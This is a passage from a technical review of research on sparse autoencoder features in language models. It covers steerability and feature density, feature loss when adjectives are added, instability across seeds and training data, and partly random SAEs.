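In the two Gemma models, the choice of layer affects how well geometry predicts steerability at least as much as model size does. The paper compares both models at layer 20 and suggests that geometry is a better predictor in larger models, but layer 20 is much deeper, relative to the whole network, in the smaller model. Two layers later, the smaller model's correlation is −0.512, almost as strong as the larger model's.

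The result carried over only weakly to Llama and not at all to Qwen. In Qwen, the features that never reached the threshold tended to be the crowded ones, the opposite of what one would expect from the Gemma results. The paper attributes this to BatchTopK training, but the Llama SAE also uses BatchTopK and still shows a relationship. Another suggested cause is that the Qwen SAE's training data left out certain unusually large activations. This is specific to Qwen and may explain more.

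Even in the Gemma models, density only helps rank features. A regression on density and two other statistics explained almost none of the variation in the strength required. A researcher could use density to decide which features to try first, but would still have to find the right strength by experiment.

The proposed explanation is entanglement. Adding $\alpha$ times one direction also adds $\alpha\cos\theta$ along a neighbor at angle $\theta$. If the neighbors also promote refusal, their effects add up and a smaller push is enough. In Gemma-2-9B, the neighbors of easily steered features were 3.4 times as closely aligned with an average refusal direction as the neighbors of hard-to-steer features. However, this average comes from the selected features themselves, so any large cluster among them would tend to align with it.

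Steering a feature would also partly affect neighbors that represent other concepts. *Look Before You Steer* did not measure such side effects, but Duan found that steering crowded features in GPT-2 moved more panel features. That test used the same strength for every feature. If a crowded feature reaches its target at a third of the strength, steering it might still cause fewer side effects overall. Testing this would require comparing crowded and isolated features at equal effect on the target.

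### Features that disappear when a phrase grows

Small differences in wording can also change which features are active. In *Beyond a Bag of Features*, Bolik, Stöpler and Andrzejak (2026) added up to five adjectives before the noun in sentences such as "This is a shovel". If every feature stood for one concept, "yellow shovel" should activate the same features as "shovel", plus some for "yellow".

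They recorded the features active on the noun, $F_0$ without adjectives and $F_k$ with $k$ of them, and calculated the share of the original features that disappeared:

$$R_k = \frac{|F_0 \setminus F_k|}{|F_0|} .$$

Across 200 such series, this share was typically between 20% and 60%. The first adjective usually caused the largest loss, and in deep layers it alone switched off about half of the features. Bolik and colleagues found the same pattern in Gemma 3 models from 270 million to 27 billion parameters, and in GPT-2 small, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B.

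Some of this loss is unavoidable in a top-k SAE, where new features have to displace old ones. The Gemma SAEs don't fix the number of active features, but some of their features may track grammar instead of meaning. For example, a feature may fire on a noun that directly follows "a". It should switch off when an adjective comes between the two words, which would fit the large effect of the first adjective.

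Counting features only as on or off also overstates some of the losses. In the smallest Gemma model, Bolik and colleagues examined lost features that had been detectable in an earlier layer. About 80% of these had pre-activations near zero on the noun, rather than strongly negative ones. In Mistral-7B, nearly all had negative pre-activations.

Instability across contexts affects clamping more than adding a fixed vector, because clamping changes the model's activations more where the feature is inactive. If "yellow" switches off a "shovel" feature, clamping that feature to a high value causes a larger change on "yellow shovel" than on "shovel".

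Bolik and colleagues used a form of steering to test whether interference between features causes the losses. They added random mixtures of up to 2,000 decoder directions, scaled to the activation's length, to the activation for the bare noun. In some early and middle layers of the Gemma models, mixtures with only positive weights switched off about as many features as real adjectives did. Mixtures with negative or mixed weights generally switched off few. In GPT-2, Llama and Mistral, all three kinds of mixture switched off many features.

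Real adjectives caused similar losses in all of these models, while the effects of the mixtures varied between them, so Bolik and colleagues conclude that interference is at most part of the cause. The test shows that a strong push can switch off features it wasn't meant to change, even if it only adds other features. But these pushes were very large and combined many directions, so steering with one feature could cause much smaller losses.

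### Retraining with a new random seed

SAE training starts from random weights, so different random seeds can produce different features. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained SAEs on identical data in the same order and changed only the seed. They paired the features of two SAEs to maximize average cosine similarity, once using the encoder vectors and once using the decoder directions. They counted a feature as shared if it had the same partner in both pairings and a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 in each.

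Two top-k SAEs with 32,768 features trained on an MLP in Pythia-160M shared only 42% of their features. SAEs with 131,000 features trained on Llama 3 8B shared 30%. When Paulo and Belrose trained nine SAEs on Pythia, about 35% of the features in each had no counterpart in any of the other eight.

Features without a counterpart can still be meaningful. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its written description predicted its activity well. The feature it was matched with in the other SAE responded to groups of characters inside longer words, and the alignment between the two was only 0.10.

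ReLU features recurred more often than top-k features, even at similar sparsity. Among top-k SAEs, features recurred less often as width or $k$ increased and more often with longer training.

Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (*Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, 2026) measured how often features reappear across 96 top-k SAEs trained on GPT-2 small. For each feature, they counted how many of the other 95 SAEs had a decoder direction with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 to that feature's own. They call a feature stable if it reappears in at least 95% of the other SAEs and unstable if it reappears in at most 5%. They also compared several SAE types at the same layer and width.

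| SAE | Active features | Variance explained | Stable features | Unstable features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 62 | 83.3% | 81.0% | 0.3% |
| ReLU | 91 | 85.6% | 76.4% | 0.6% |
| Top-k | 32 | 86.2% | 61.9% | 5.3% |
| Top-k | 64 | 89.2% | 52.2% | 9.8% |
| BatchTopK | 64 | 89.2% | 52.3% | 9.7% |
| JumpReLU | 58 | 88.4% | 62.0% | 3.4% |

At about 60 active features, the ReLU SAE has the most stable features but reconstructs activations worst. Poor reconstruction can't fully explain the stability, because the ReLU SAE with 91 active features still has more stable features than the top-k SAE with 32, even though the two explain almost the same share of the variance.

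Features that recur can still mix concepts. Mueller and colleagues' ReLU features steered less selectively than their top-k features, although those SAEs were far denser than the ones in this table. A mixed feature can recur in every run if mixing lowers the training error. In the earlier example of two concepts and one active feature per token, mixing gives better reconstruction, so training should produce mixed features whatever the seed.

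Unstable features also seem to affect the language model less. They are active on 0.18% of tokens on average, compared with 0.44% for stable ones, and they more often track word fragments, capital letters or punctuation. Gerasimov and colleagues switched off four times as many unstable features as stable ones to make up for the difference in frequency, but switching off the unstable ones still had much less effect on reconstruction and next-token prediction.

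The unstable features of one SAE span nearly the same region of activation space as those of another, but the SAEs divide that region along different directions, so the instability is not random noise. In the same way, two people can describe the same point on a map by its distance north and east or by its distance northeast and northwest. In artificial data, concepts confined to a shared two-dimensional plane reappeared in only about a quarter of the SAEs, while the other concepts reappeared almost every time. Gerasimov and colleagues don't claim that this explains every unstable feature.

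If an unstable feature's direction depends partly on the random seed, the feature may mix several nearby concepts, and steering with it could change all of them. None of the seed studies tested this by steering. Longer training wouldn't remove the problem, because the share of unstable features leveled off at about 8% after 10 billion tokens. Combining SAEs helped more. Gerasimov and colleagues collected the features that reappeared most often across runs, built a new SAE from them and trained it briefly. The new SAE reconstructed activations about as well as an ordinary one.

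Researchers can't use Gemma Scope's public SAEs to test how much the features depend on the random seed, because all of the SAEs started from the same one. Paulo and Belrose learned this from the interpretability team at Google DeepMind, which made the collection.

### Retraining with less data

The amount of training data also affects which features an SAE learns. Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026), in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, trained SAEs on 5, 25 or 50 million activations and compared their features with those of a reference SAE trained on 500 million. They used the same definition of a shared feature as Paulo and Belrose. For Gemma-2-2B, the table shows the share of features with a match in the reference SAE.

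| SAE type | 5 million | 25 million | 50 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 28.4% | 41.1% | 47.3% |
| BatchTopK | 2.2% | 16.9% | 28.9% |

Reconstruction came close to the reference with far less data. Several other test scores stayed close to it or fluctuated without a clear trend. Two SAEs can therefore perform almost equally well on standard tests even when most of their features differ.

Features matched at lower cosine similarity can represent unrelated concepts. In one pair with an average cosine similarity between 0.4 and 0.6, one feature was for medical topics such as cancer and the other was for mathematical expressions and code. A pair above 0.8 had almost identical descriptions, both about comparative adjectives and adverbs.

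The percentages probably overstate how well features would survive full retraining. In two of the three matched pairs that Ghosh and colleagues list, the features have the same index in both SAEs, which would be very unlikely unless the SAEs had started from the same random weights. The ReLU advantage agrees with the seed studies, but the SAEs were not compared at equal sparsity. Some of the ReLU SAEs had 1,000 or more active features per token, while the BatchTopK SAEs had 80 or 160.

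### Comparison with partly random SAEs

A feature that reappears should also steer better than a random direction. Korznikov and colleagues' partly random SAEs are useful here because one version keeps its decoder directions fixed at their random starting values. Another version lets each direction move but keeps its cosine with the starting direction at 0.8 or higher. A third has a random encoder and trains only the activation thresholds and the decoder. The table shows results for BatchTopK SAEs with 160 active features at layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B.

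| Version | Variance explained | Probing with one feature | Causal editing (RAVEL) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 85.2% | 0.721 | 0.720 |
| Decoder close to random start | 78.5% | 0.659 | 0.728 |
| Random decoder | 57.0% | 0.692 | 0.554 |
| Random encoder | 47.5% | 0.638 | 0.641 |

The causal editing score is the closest to a test of steering. The fully random decoder directions achieved little, since an edit that does nothing would score 0.5. In this case, the score distinguishes learned directions from random ones. Across all models, layers and versions, the fully trained SAEs were significantly better at causal editing in 20 of 30 comparisons.

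Surprisingly, decoder directions close to their random start did as well as fully trained ones. These directions can still represent real concepts, because a vector of length 1 with a cosine of 0.8 to its starting direction can have a component of 0.6 in any perpendicular direction. In a space with 2,304 dimensions, nearly every concept is almost perpendicular to a given random vector. Training can therefore give the feature a substantial component along a real concept, and steering with that feature will push activations along the concept by up to about 0.6 per unit of strength. When Korznikov and colleagues raised the minimum cosine to 0.95, the largest possible perpendicular component shrank to 0.31 and the editing score fell to 0.681.

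The result still shows that an SAE can pass an editing test even though its directions are typically at least 53 degrees away from any given concept. The test also edits many features at once, so it doesn't show how well any one of them steers. At layer 19, all versions scored between 0.49 and 0.51, too close to 0.5 to compare the versions.

Top-k SAEs recovered more concepts than other SAEs on artificial data, where Korznikov and colleagues knew the true concepts. When all 3,200 concepts were equally common, the top-k SAE recovered 99.9% of them, while BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka SAEs recovered almost none. When some concepts were much more common than others, as in real text, the top-k SAE recovered 43% and the others recovered 7% to 9%. But on real activations, partly random top-k SAEs again scored close to fully trained ones, so the advantage may be specific to the artificial data.

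Retraining SAEs with new seeds can reveal a failure that doesn't show up in interpretability scores. Gerasimov and colleagues trained SAEs on a GPT-2 with random weights, which had learned nothing about language. The features could still get high interpretability scores, but very few reappeared across seeds.

### From one model to another

Few of these studies isolate the effect of the language model. Duan's settings differ in SAE type as well as model, and Paulo and Belrose's Llama SAEs are four times as wide as their Pythia SAEs. Greater width by itself lowers the overlap between seeds. Wang and colleagues used the same SAE designs on three models, and the design that steered best differed between models.

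Bolik and colleagues provide the best evidence on model size, because they studied Gemma 3 models that differ a hundredfold in size and used one family of SAEs for all of them. They found a substantial loss of features at every size. It is safest to assume that other results apply only to the combination of model and SAE tested.

| Model | SAE type | What was tested | What held |
|---|---|---|---|
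| Pythia-70M | ReLU | Choosing clean features in advance (Duan) | Better stability, no clear gain in collateral |
| GPT-2 small | ReLU | Choosing clean features in advance (Duan) | Better stability and less collateral |
| Gemma-2-2B | JumpReLU | Choosing clean features in advance (Duan) | No gain in stability, 4% less collateral |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Top-k | Choosing clean features in advance (Duan) | No clear gain in stability, 26% less collateral |
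| Gemma-2-2B and 9B | JumpReLU | Whether crowded features need less push (*Look Before You Steer*) | Yes, except at the deepest layer tested in the 2B model |
| Llama-3.1-8B | BatchTopK | Whether crowded features need less push (*Look Before You Steer*) | Yes, but weakly |
| Qwen3-8B | BatchTopK | Whether crowded features need less push (*Look Before You Steer*) | No |
| Gemma 3, 270M to 27B | JumpReLU with Matryoshka training | Whether a noun keeps its features after adding adjectives (Bolik and colleagues) | Only in part, with substantial losses at every size |
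| Pythia-160M | Top-k | New random seed (Paulo and Belrose) | 42% of features shared |
| Llama 3 8B | Top-k | New random seed (Paulo and Belrose) | 30% of features shared |
| GPT-2 small | ReLU, JumpReLU, top-k | New random seeds (Gerasimov and colleagues) | ReLU features recurred most often, top-k features least often |
| Gemma-2-2B | ReLU, BatchTopK | A tenth of the training data (Ghosh and colleagues) | Reconstruction held, but only 47% (ReLU) and 29% (BatchTopK) of features matched |
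| Gemma-2-2B, layer 12 | BatchTopK | Causal editing against partly random SAEs (Korznikov and colleagues) | Better than fully random directions, no better than directions kept near a random start |
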